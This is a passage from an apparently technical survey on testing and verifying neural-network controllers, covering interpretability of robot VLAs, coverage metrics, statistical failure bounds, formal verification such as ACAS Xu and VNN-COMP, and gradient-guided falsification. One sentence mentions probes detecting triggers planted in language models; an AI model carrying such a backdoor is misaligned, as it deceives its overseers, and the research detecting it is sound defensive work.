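Robot research has followed the same order. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) asked whether VLAs look for the object named in the instruction or replay a movement towards the place where it used to be. They recorded a VLA's activations during one task and wrote them into the network during another, a technique called activation patching. When they did this in two late layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements, the arm's movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 99.6% of cases, by their measure and excluding near ties. Random activations of the same size did no better than chance.

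Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the recorded position, where it closed on nothing or picked up the wrong block. They conclude that the network ties its movements to fixed positions in the workspace, so moving an object should make it fail. However, benchmark tests had already shown that failure. In one benchmark, OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero and π0.5's to at most 38% when objects were moved slightly.

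The experiment may not explain the failure either. Without the recorded activations, the physical arm reached for the object in its new position. Late layers may encode a movement that the network has already chosen. If so, replaying their activations would send the arm to the old position even if the network normally works out the target from the camera image.

### Can a picture of the network's attention be trusted?

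The main objection to inspection is that people can invent a convincing explanation for almost any picture of a network's internals. Much of the evidence concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) used such maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* to study what strong game-playing agents attend to and whether they act for the right reasons.

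Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested explanations of this kind in 2020 by changing the game. Suppose a saliency map highlights the score display, and a researcher concludes that the agent uses the score to decide when to take risks. If that is right, changing only the score should change the agent's moves. If the moves stay the same, the explanation is wrong. Their paper's title calls saliency maps "exploratory not explanatory", and Bush and colleagues cite the paper as their reason for avoiding such methods.

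In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random ones and found that some kinds of saliency map hardly changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same before and after the swap must mostly reflect the image, and it cannot reveal a flaw that the network acquired in training.

The objection is weaker against ThirdEye, which also relies on maps of this kind, because Stocco and colleagues checked its alarms against actual departures from the road. A prediction about an untested situation has not been checked in this way.

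Probes can also mislead, because they can detect information that has little influence on a robot's movement. Grant and colleagues found that a probe could identify the type of instruction from a VLA's activations with over 99% accuracy. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 runs.

### Intervention as the test of an explanation

The usual reply is to test the claim with an intervention. If a feature has the role a researcher claims, clamping it, patching it or editing the weights behind it should change behaviour in a way the researcher can predict. The CoinRun edits and the Sokoban plans passed this test, as did most of the OpenVLA motion features that Ahmed and colleagues clamped.

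An intervention can test a prediction made from the weights alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* groups neurons by the words their output weights favour, such as "fast" or "slow", then clamps each group while OpenVLA controls a simulated arm. The arm moved 28% farther on average with the "fast" groups clamped than with the "slow" ones.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows how precise such changes have become. Each of its features is a block of three numbers instead of a single number, so it can represent a quantity such as a position in space. In the test, two objects lie at opposite ends of a table and the instruction names one of them. Full activation patching redirects the planned reach to the other object. In a late layer, editing one block had 99.7% of that effect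 in scenes not used to choose the block. In an earlier layer that processes the image, editing about 20 blocks had 85% of the effect.

The paper also finds a feature linked to recovering from a failed attempt and traces it to fewer than 1.4% of the tokens in the robot's fine-tuning data. Masking those tokens removed the recovery behaviour. Inspection thus predicted which data the robot's recovery depended on, although the researchers again created the failure themselves.

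*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that changing a behaviour by intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the exact mechanism behind it. An intervention that has no effect is not decisive either, because networks often represent the same thing several times. In the VLAs that Grant and colleagues studied, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the network.

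### From explanation to prediction

An intervention shows how a network behaves after someone changes it, but predicting an unknown failure requires predicting how the unchanged network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Two 2025 studies address this kind of prediction directly, though not on controllers.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained hundreds of small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial tasks. As with the coin and the end of the level, more than one rule fitted the training data perfectly. The researchers looked for patterns in each network's attention, which controls how it combines parts of the input. Patterns observed only on familiar data predicted which rule the network would follow on unfamiliar data. Yet removing the patterns showed that some had been suppressing the rule they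 predicted. An internal pattern can therefore predict behaviour even if it fails a simple causal test.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that features with a causal role in a language model's answer predicted whether it would be correct on unfamiliar inputs better than features chosen without regard to cause. The two results are compatible, since a sign can be useful without being a cause, and causes may be more reliable when conditions change. But a sign that is only correlated with failure has to be calibrated on networks whose failures are known. Li and colleagues could do this because they had hundreds of networks, but a team testing a car or a robot may have only one.

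*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current interpretability. Researchers keep trying because, as Barez and colleagues explain, two networks can give the same outputs in every test even though one relies on a shortcut that stops working when conditions change. Inspection might reveal the difference. Probes have already detected triggers that researchers planted in language models, but in those experiments somebody knew what to look for.

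The review calls the assumption that understanding a network's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested", and says it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly. It also raises the possibility that the same safety tasks could be done just as well without looking inside the network. For the CoinRun agent they could, because a simple test, moving the coin, exposed a failure that a detailed inspection had missed.

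## What can be concluded when no failure is found?

When a search finds no failure, either the controller is safe or the search missed its failures. This doubt remains for the 12 controllers in which Song and colleagues found no failure. Testers can get more assurance in three ways. Coverage measures describe how much the tests exercised, for example how much of the input space or the specification. Statistical bounds put an upper limit on how often the controller can fail. Verification proves that no input in a stated set leads to a violation. Coverage gives the weakest assurance. Verification gives the strongest, but it needs the network's weights and, to cover a whole run, equations for the plant.

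### Coverage of inputs and states

The simplest measure of coverage divides the range of each input into intervals and counts the combinations the tests reached. For the simulated car with ten control points, ten intervals per point give 10¹⁰ combinations. A budget of 1,500 simulations can reach at most 0.000015% of them.

Combinatorial testing only requires that, for any two control points, every combination of their intervals occurs in at least one test. The ten control points form 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, so there are 4,500 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, and about 300 random tests would cover 95%. However, breaking the car's speed limit takes several high throttle values in the same test, and a set of tests can cover every pair without including a test that holds the throttle near its maximum throughout. Covering every group of three control points would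 come closer, but there are 120,000 combinations to cover.

Intervals make little sense for the pixels of a camera image. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compresses each image to a few numbers with an autoencoder, then counts combinations of those numbers.

In closed loop, very different inputs can also lead to the same states, so a tester may care more about which states the system has visited. Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) point out in *NExG* that existing falsification tools give a designer little help with measuring coverage or exploring new regions. Their tool takes a target state that the designer wants the system to visit at a chosen time, simulates one run, and measures how far that run was from the target. A trained network then estimates how to change the starting state to close part of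 the distance. For example, if the closed loop halves every deviation by the chosen time, moving the final state by 1 requires moving the starting state by 2. The tool repeats these shifts and runs new simulations along the way to correct the network's errors.

Goyal and colleagues tested the tool on 20 systems with neural controllers and up to six state variables. A designer could use it to try to reach each cell of a grid in turn. A cell that the tool never reaches may be unreachable, but the failed attempts do not prove this.

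### Coverage of the specification

A run can satisfy a requirement without testing it. For example, Song and colleagues' cruise control must recover when the gap falls too low. If the gap never falls too low during a run, the run passes without showing whether the controller can recover as required.

In *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage*, Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020) measure how much of an STL formula the tests have exercised. They translate the formula into an automaton, a set of locations joined by transitions. Each transition has a condition on the current signals, so every run traces a path through the automaton. Location coverage is the share of locations that at least one test has visited, and transition coverage is the same measure for transitions.

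The example has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, c and d. Whenever a has been at least 4 for two steps in a row, the system must respond within one step. If b is zero or negative, c must reach 4, and otherwise d must reach 6. The automaton has 14 transitions and five locations, one of which stands for a violation. Two short tests visited three locations and took five transitions, which gives 60% location coverage and 36% transition coverage.

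A safe system cannot reach 100% on this measure, because it never enters the violation location. It may also miss other locations for harmless reasons. For example, a system that always responds immediately never enters the locations for a pending response. Bartocci and colleagues found that most of the testing effort went into attempting transitions that no input could trigger, and testing alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible.

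Another test used a simulated aircraft elevator system with a conventional controller and 426 internal state variables. The automaton for one of its requirements had 241 locations. Random testing visited 10 of them (4%) in 12,000 simulations, while a method that steered towards unvisited locations reached 110 (46%) in 12,986. When aimed at the violation location, this method found a violation after 32 simulations, while an ordinary falsifier found none in 12,000. Someone with only the falsifier's result might have concluded that the system was safe, but the low coverage of the random tests would have been a reason to doubt it.

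### Neuron coverage and its refinements

Neuron coverage applies the same idea to the inside of the network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give the original definition, for a set of tests T and a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (total number of neurons)

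If 34 of the 40 neurons in the small cruise controller exceed the threshold at some point in the tests, coverage is 85%. Later measures replace the single threshold with finer targets, many based on each neuron's range of values on the training data. The table applies several of these measures to one invented neuron. Its training range was 0 to 10, and four tests gave it activations of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12.

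| Measure | Targets for each neuron | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 5 | exceed the threshold | 1 of 1 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 5 | fall in each of five equal sections of the training range | 2 of 5 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | fall below the range, and rise above it | 1 of 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | rise above the range | 1 of 1 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | be among the k most active neurons in its layer | depends on the other neurons |

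Surprise Coverage measures how far each test's activations, taken across many neurons together, are from those on the training data. It then divides the range of distances into intervals and counts the intervals that the tests reach.

The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage in ordinary software is weak. Low code coverage is a clear warning because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. A neural network, however, computes every neuron for every input, and a neuron that has exceeded a threshold once may still contribute to an error at another value or in combination with other neurons. A few inputs are also usually enough for high neuron coverage, as Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) note in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*.

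### Does neuron coverage track faults?

Most of the evidence suggests that neuron coverage is a poor predictor of how many faults a set of tests will find. Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied five image classifiers on four datasets. They grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, because a tester learns little more from a hundred errors with the same cause than from one. In sets of natural images, they found no correlation between the existing coverage measures and the number of faults.

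A measure of how varied the images were did much better, even though it used no information from the network under test. It uses a separate, pretrained network to turn each image into a feature vector, then computes the squared volume that these vectors span. Two unit vectors at right angles give a value of 1, while two that point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.9, give 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so similar images score lower.

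Studies of adversarial images reach similar conclusions. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 classifiers and retrained each on three sets of adversarial images, for a total of 100 networks. Coverage had only a limited correlation with the networks' resistance to attack.

Yang and colleagues found that networks retrained on test images that raised coverage were not significantly better than networks retrained on images that did not raise it. Searches that used the network's gradients also exposed more errors than searches that tried to raise coverage.

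All of these studies used image classifiers and stored images. A wrong output from a controller does not necessarily make the whole system fail, so the link between neuron coverage and closed-loop failures may be even weaker. Researchers have nevertheless continued to study coverage. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) review 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and list the relation between coverage and the aims of testing among the open challenges.

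### The dispute over Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues introduced a more elaborate measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), in 2023. They argued that thresholds discard most of the information in an activation, and that a good measure should also reflect how neurons vary together. For each layer with m neurons, NLC takes the covariances of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron with itself, and averages their absolute values:

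NLC of a layer = (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j) / m²

The total is the sum over layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC did better than earlier measures.

Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage measure, because its value can fall as tests are added. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

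Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this problem and proposed updating the value only when a new test raises it. But the result then depends on the order of the tests. For example, the value rises to 25 and then to 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first, but reaches 100 and stays there if +10 and −10 come first. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of six combinations of network and dataset. The lowest value was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on a dataset of small images, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

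NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to tell what share of the testing is done. Yuan and colleagues argued in their original paper that coverage of neural networks is not directly comparable to code coverage, and that testers should simply try to raise NLC. Kim and colleagues object that this doesn't tell testers when to stop. They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. They see this as a problem because Yuan and colleagues meant NLC to reflect every layer, though they mention the possible defence that deep layers represent the most meaningful features.

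Kim and colleagues also dispute part of the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had ranked test sets in advance and checked which measures reproduced the ranking. They ranked ordinary images above slightly altered images that the network still classified correctly. When Kim and colleagues ran both sets on 101 deliberately faulty networks, the altered images exposed 46 and the ordinary images exposed 44. This result does not support the original ranking, though a difference of two does not show that the altered images are better.

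Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped develop the rival Surprise Coverage, but their arithmetic is easy to check. The dependence on order matters less if two test sets have very different scores, and a fixed order makes the result repeatable. The missing upper limit is more serious for a team that has found no failures, because the team cannot tell from a score of 3.7 how much remains untested. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can still help generate tests, and they think Yuan and colleagues designed their experiment on that use well.

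### What a clean record of random tests shows

Random tests support a statement about the failure rate itself. If a controller fails with probability p on each run, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean runs and about 0.2% after 1,500. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in that many runs would be less than 5%.

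A low failure rate doesn't rule out failures. On the speed-limit requirement, uniform random sampling found no violations in 15,000 simulations, which gives an upper bound of 0.02% on the failure rate, yet FReaK found a violation in every attempt. Both results can hold because violating inputs are very rare among uniformly random ones.

The failure rate also depends on how testers draw the inputs. A driver who keeps the accelerator fully pressed produces the violating input every time. Testers can therefore infer little about failure rates on the road from a bound based on uniformly random inputs, unless real inputs have a similar distribution.

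Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to test drives of self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal injuries per 100 million miles. If r is the rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a fatality is about e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

n = 2.996 / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years just to show that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring their fatality rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 fatalities, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, that many fatalities would occur over about 8.8 billion miles.

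Simulation can supply runs much faster, but then the bound applies to failures in the simulator. In either setting, strictly speaking, the count of runs must restart after any change to the network, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

### Why an optimiser's runs do not count

The 3/n bound does not hold for an optimiser's runs, because it chooses each input using earlier results. An optimiser that works well tests dangerous regions more often than random sampling does, so finding no failure may be stronger evidence of safety. But one stuck in a local minimum may simulate almost the same run a thousand times. Without knowing which happened, nobody can infer a failure rate from the number of simulations.

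Simulated annealing and SOAR found no failures in Song and colleagues' PPO fuel controller in 18,000 simulations. If these had been independent random runs, the upper bound on the failure probability would have been about 0.02%. But Nelder-Mead easily made the controller fail, so the other two methods found no failures mostly because of how they searched.

The bound applies to whole attempts if each one starts independently. If 30 attempts find no failure, this search, with this budget, probably finds one less than 10% of the time, a rate that depends on the search as well as the controller.

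### Restoring a guarantee

Part-X searches for violations and also estimates what share of the input space violates the requirement. It divides the space into regions, simulates a sample of inputs in each and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values. It classifies a region as satisfying the requirement if the Gaussian process predicts with high confidence that robustness is positive throughout the region, and as violating it if the prediction is negative with high confidence. It divides the uncertain regions again and runs more simulations in them.

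Suppose, for example, that Part-X classifies 90% of the space as safe, and that its upper bound on the violating share of the remaining 10% is 0.7%. The bound for the whole space is then 0.07%, ignoring the small chance that the first classification is wrong. Khandait and colleagues report the same figure for the speed limit. Unlike the 3/n bound, this bound depends on the Gaussian processes describing robustness well.

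Conformal methods need no such model. After searching with any optimiser, the tester draws n fresh inputs at random from a fixed distribution and records the lowest robustness among these runs. One more run drawn the same way is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 runs, so the chance that its robustness is the lowest is at most 1/(n + 1). With 299 fresh runs, all of them safe, the next run fails with probability at most 1/300, or 0.33%.

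This is lower than the 1% from the earlier formula because the conformal figure is an average over all the sets of fresh runs that the tester might have drawn. The 3/n bound is a stricter guarantee that holds for at least 95% of such sets.

The same idea can correct a surrogate that predicts robustness. The tester compares the surrogate's predictions with 199 fresh simulations and takes the second-largest overestimate of robustness as a safety margin. For a new random input, the true robustness is at least the prediction minus this margin with probability at least 99%. The guarantee does not hold for an input chosen because the surrogate gave it an extreme prediction, and the 1% of errors may be concentrated among the dangerous inputs.

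### Proving a property from the weights

Verification can rule out a violation for infinitely many inputs at once. For a neural network, it usually starts with a set of inputs and computes bounds on the outputs, one layer at a time. Consider a tiny controller with one input and two neurons:

u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

Suppose the requirement is that u is never negative. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Their difference u is then bounded by 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds include negative values, so they do not prove the requirement, even though it holds. The true range of u is [0, 1], because u equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic combines extreme values of the two neurons that no single x produces together.

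Splitting the input range at x = 1 solves the problem:

- For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron lies in [0, 1] and the second is always 0, so u is in [0, 1].
- For x between 1 and 2, the first lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so u is in [0, 2].

In both halves u is at least 0, which proves the requirement even though the upper bound is still too high.

Many modern verifiers reduce the need for splitting by bounding each neuron with straight lines. On this range, ReLU(x) is simply x, and ReLU(x − 1) lies on or below the line x/2, so u ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0. For the upper bound, ReLU(x − 1) lies on or above the line α(x − 1) for any α between 0 and 1. Choosing α = 1 gives u ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. Together, these bounds give the exact range of u, [0, 1], without any split.

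The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, chooses such slopes automatically. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, a method that repeatedly divides a problem and discards the parts it has settled (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When the bounds are still too loose, it can split the input range or treat a neuron's active and inactive cases separately. With 300 ReLU neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so the method is practical only if tight bounds settle most of them early.

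Ladner and colleagues explain that many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds the network's calculations. If an output is extremely close to the limit, a verifier's result can be wrong for the running network. Verifiers may also contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one of its benchmarks is designed to expose false proofs.

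### From one decision to a whole run

A proof about the controller's output u covers only one decision, but a controller makes many decisions in a run. Closed-loop reachability computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the whole period analyzed, from every starting state considered. If any set does, the result is inconclusive, because the sets may include states that the system cannot reach.

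The extra states can multiply from step to step. Suppose the plant adds the command to the state, and the controller always commands minus half the state:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −x(t)/2

The true state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within about 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, so it adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. Each further step makes the interval 1.5 times as wide, so after ten steps it extends from about −58 to 58.

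Better methods track how the command depends on the state. Here they would represent the state as a number e between −1 and 1 and the command as −e/2, so the sum is e/2 and the error disappears. With a real network and a nonlinear plant, each step still adds some error. If each step adds 0.01 and the closed loop halves earlier errors at every step, the total never exceeds 0.02. If the closed loop instead increases earlier errors by 10% per step, the total passes 11 after 50 steps, and the 50-second cruise-control run has 500 steps.

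A verifier can start from smaller sets, but their number grows quickly with the number of state variables. The cruise-control model has six, so dividing each variable's range into ten gives a million starting sets. FReaK also computes reachable sets, but for a surrogate fitted to data, so a safe result does not prove that the real system is safe.

A Lyapunov function avoids following the run step by step. It is a function V of the state that behaves like energy, with its lowest value at the target. Suppose one can prove that V falls at every step:

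V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x), for every x with V(x) < c, except at the target itself

A run that starts in this region can never leave it. The proof covers only a single step, so no errors accumulate. One VNN-COMP benchmark asks verifiers to check this kind of condition for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The benchmark uses a small neural network to approximate the drone's equations of motion. A successful proof would therefore apply to the approximation, and someone would still have to bound its difference from the original equations.

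### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case for neural-network verification is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. An early prototype looked these up in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in about 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. It has five inputs, describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

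The compressed networks only approximate the table, and tests could not cover every combination of five continuous inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that could handle networks of this size. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The verifier lets a candidate solution temporarily break the ReLU rule, then tries to repair it. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only if the repairs keep failing, rather than splitting every neuron at the start.

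Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks. One property is that a network must not choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Using Reluplex, they proved it for all 42 networks they checked. They found a counterexample to another property, which limits the advisories that may follow a weak left turn. They also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Some of their proofs took more than a day.

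Verification has since become much faster. VNN-COMP 2026 includes 186 questions about the 45 networks and allows six hours for all of them, an average of less than two minutes each. However, each question still concerns a single decision. A sequence of advisories can lead the aircraft into a collision even if each one is acceptable at the moment it is given.

Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They rounded the aircraft's positions and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of decisions to check. They then worked backwards from states in which the two aircraft were too close, computing which earlier states and advisories could have led to each one and keeping only those in which the network would have chosen that advisory. If every such path had ended before reaching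 a possible start of an encounter, the rounded system would have been safe.

Some paths survived, but these could be effects of the rounding, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to a collision. They had made the task as easy as possible for the controller, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight ahead. The counterexamples concern the neural compression of an early prototype, so they do not show that any version in service is unsafe, but they were found five years after the first proofs about the same networks.

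### The latest competition results

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. α,β-CROWN came first in the overall ranking, which covers all kinds of networks, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA. NNV and CORA can also analyse closed loops. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Most entrants look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. SuperSimple, which came ninth, searches with the network's gradients, then makes only one attempt at a proof, using straight-line bounds, and reports "unknown" if that does not settle the question. SobolBox, a black-box tool that came twelfth, reports a property as satisfied if its search finds no violation and the outputs it observed stay within the limits. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong.

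Besides ACAS Xu and the drone, the control benchmarks include 12 networks that combine controllers with safety certificates, a network for taxiing aircraft, and 50 questions about a nonlinear adaptive cruise control. The cruise-control benchmark uses a new specification format that, unlike the older one, can express nonlinear conditions and link several networks, or several uses of the same network, in a single question.

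The problems in VNN-COMP concern a network's outputs over a set of inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that ARCH-COMP, which also compares falsifiers, has a separate yearly category for closed loops with neural controllers.

Camera images pose a further problem, because a verifier needs an exact description of the inputs it should consider. It is easy to describe small changes to the pixels of one photograph, but hard to describe every image of a car 20 metres ahead. One benchmark uses a second network to generate the images from five numbers, which are the distance to the car and four values that represent the surroundings. The verifier can then work with ranges for these numbers, although any proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

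Network size also still limits verification. The benchmark for vision Transformers, the type of image network used in many VLAs, has models with only two or three layers because its designers shrank them to make verification feasible. The two models classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verification questions only cover changes to each pixel of at most 1/255 of its range.

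## Does knowledge of the internals make the search better?

Verification needs the network's weights, but a search can run with or without internal information, so researchers can measure how much that information helps. In most of the few experiments that do this, it helped, sometimes greatly. However, some of these experiments also changed something else, such as how widely the search explored. Results from using activations alone are mixed.

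### Following gradients through the closed loop

The clearest gain comes from gradients. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) tested the steam condenser with a recurrent controller that later became the SC benchmark in ARCH-COMP, using the same requirement and input range as the competition.

Their search simulates a run and finds its critical time, the moment that determines the robustness. It then works out how a small change to the input at each earlier moment would change the state at the critical time. As a simple example, take the loop from the previous section, in which the controller commands minus half the state, and add an outside input w:

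x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) = x(t)/2 + w(t)

Suppose the critical time is step 3. Raising w(2) by 1 raises x(3) by 1, while the same increase in w(1) raises it by 0.5 and in w(0) by 0.25. To increase x(3), a search should therefore change the latest input, w(2), the most. If the controller commanded −0.9x instead, the three effects would be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The gradient reflects how strongly the controller reacts to the state, which a black-box search has to find by trial and error.

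For a real system, the search uses linear approximations of the closed loop, plant and network together, at many moments along the run:

dx/dt ≈ A(t)x + B(t)w

Starting from the critical time t\*, it computes a vector λ backwards in time:

λ(t\*) = x(t\*) − z, with dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀλ

Here z is the point on the edge of the unsafe region closest to the run. The search then changes the input at each time t by −hB(t)ᵀλ(t), where h is the step size, and simulates again.

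Gradient steps alone did not falsify the condenser requirement. Starting from three constant inputs, they lowered the robustness from about 0.2 to about 0.0003, but never below zero. One reason may be that the search aims at the edge of the unsafe region, so λ shrinks as the run approaches it. Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combined the gradient steps with each of two black-box searches from S-TaLiRo, uniform random sampling and simulated annealing. The combined search switched to gradient steps after 50 inputs in a row without improvement for random sampling, or 30 for annealing. They ran each version 50 times, for at most 60 seconds each time.

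| Search | Successful runs out of 50 | Average lowest robustness | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 0.0843 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 0.0503 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradient steps | 50 | −0.0018 | 87.5 |
| Annealing with gradient steps | 50 | −0.0016 | 62.3 |

The two black-box searches ran far more simulations and found nothing, so extra exploration cannot explain this gain. Part of the gain may come from being able to change the input at every moment, since S-TaLiRo's own searches normally adjust a fixed number of control points.

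The gain may not require looking inside the system. Yaghoubi and Fainekos took the linear approximations from the simulation software, which computes them from the model's equations. They note that one can also estimate them numerically, by making small changes and observing the effect, so the method could work on a black box. FReaK's success on the same requirement supports this, because its linear model came from simulated runs alone.

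So the useful information is probably how the closed loop responds to small changes. Access to the model provides this information faster and more accurately, but a tester can also get it from simulations. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's gradient method also needs smooth activation functions, so it can't handle ReLU networks without an extension.

### FalsifAI: exploring with neuron coverage

FalsifAI uses activations to decide which inputs deserve a closer search. Guo and colleagues describe it as the first coverage-guided falsifier for systems with neural controllers. It has two loops:

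- The outer loop explores. It generates input signals and puts those that raise a coverage measure in a queue.
- The inner loop takes a signal from the queue and makes small changes to it, trying to lower the robustness until the requirement fails.

Ordinary neuron coverage ignores time, so Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, in *FalsifAI*, defined eight measures for networks that act repeatedly. Under one of them, a neuron counts as covered if its activation rises by more than a threshold h within an interval I. If h is 0.5 and I is one second, a neuron that jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 in half a second, perhaps because the car ahead brakes hard, is covered, but one that climbs steadily between the same values over ten seconds is not. Ordinary coverage with a threshold of 0.5 would count both. Other measures require a neuron to stay above a threshold for some minimum time, or to rise or fall without interruption.

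Zhang and colleagues evaluated FalsifAI on 18 controllers for cruise control, fuel control and a power converter. On six cruise-control systems, with 30 attempts each, it did much better than Breach and S-TaLiRo. But neither of those tools has FalsifAI's outer loop or its information about neurons, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

A third competitor has the same structure as FalsifAI but measures coverage of the input space instead of the neurons, which separates the effect of added exploration from the effect of inspecting the network. Lyu's *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes FalsifAI's results on the six systems as "close to or better than" this version's, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FalsifAI was not always better. Where the two were close, most of FalsifAI's advantage over Breach and S-TaLiRo must have come from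 the added exploration, which needs no access to the network.

The activations probably contributed something as well, since Zhang and colleagues concluded that the neuron-based measures guided the search better than input coverage did. But the cruise-control results suggest that this contribution was modest.

Mosaic's results also show that exploration can be valuable without much guidance, since its version with random exploration sometimes beat the full tool.

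### Coverage of neurons or of outputs?

A tester who wants wider exploration can also measure coverage of the network's outputs. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, compared this with neuron coverage by running one search with eleven different strategies. They tested networks for visual prostheses, which turn a camera image into electrical pulses for electrodes in the retina or the brain. An output is unsafe if it breaks one of several limits, for example on the charge at an electrode or on the total current:

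charge: pᵢaᵢ ≤ ε₁ for every electrode i

current: a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ ε₂

Here pᵢ is the duration of the pulse at electrode i, aᵢ is its amplitude, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits for the device.

The search alters images, for instance by rotating or blurring them, and checks every output against the limits. When a coverage measure guides the search, it keeps an altered image for further changes only if the image raises coverage. The eleven strategies included simple baselines without coverage, neuron coverage, and new measures that do not use the network's internals.

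The two strategies that found the most unsafe outputs, and the most varied ones, both used outputs to guide the search. One favours images that push the pulses towards the safety limits, and the other favours images that produce new patterns of stimulation across the electrodes. This makes sense because the limits apply to outputs, whereas neuron coverage is only weakly linked to faults.

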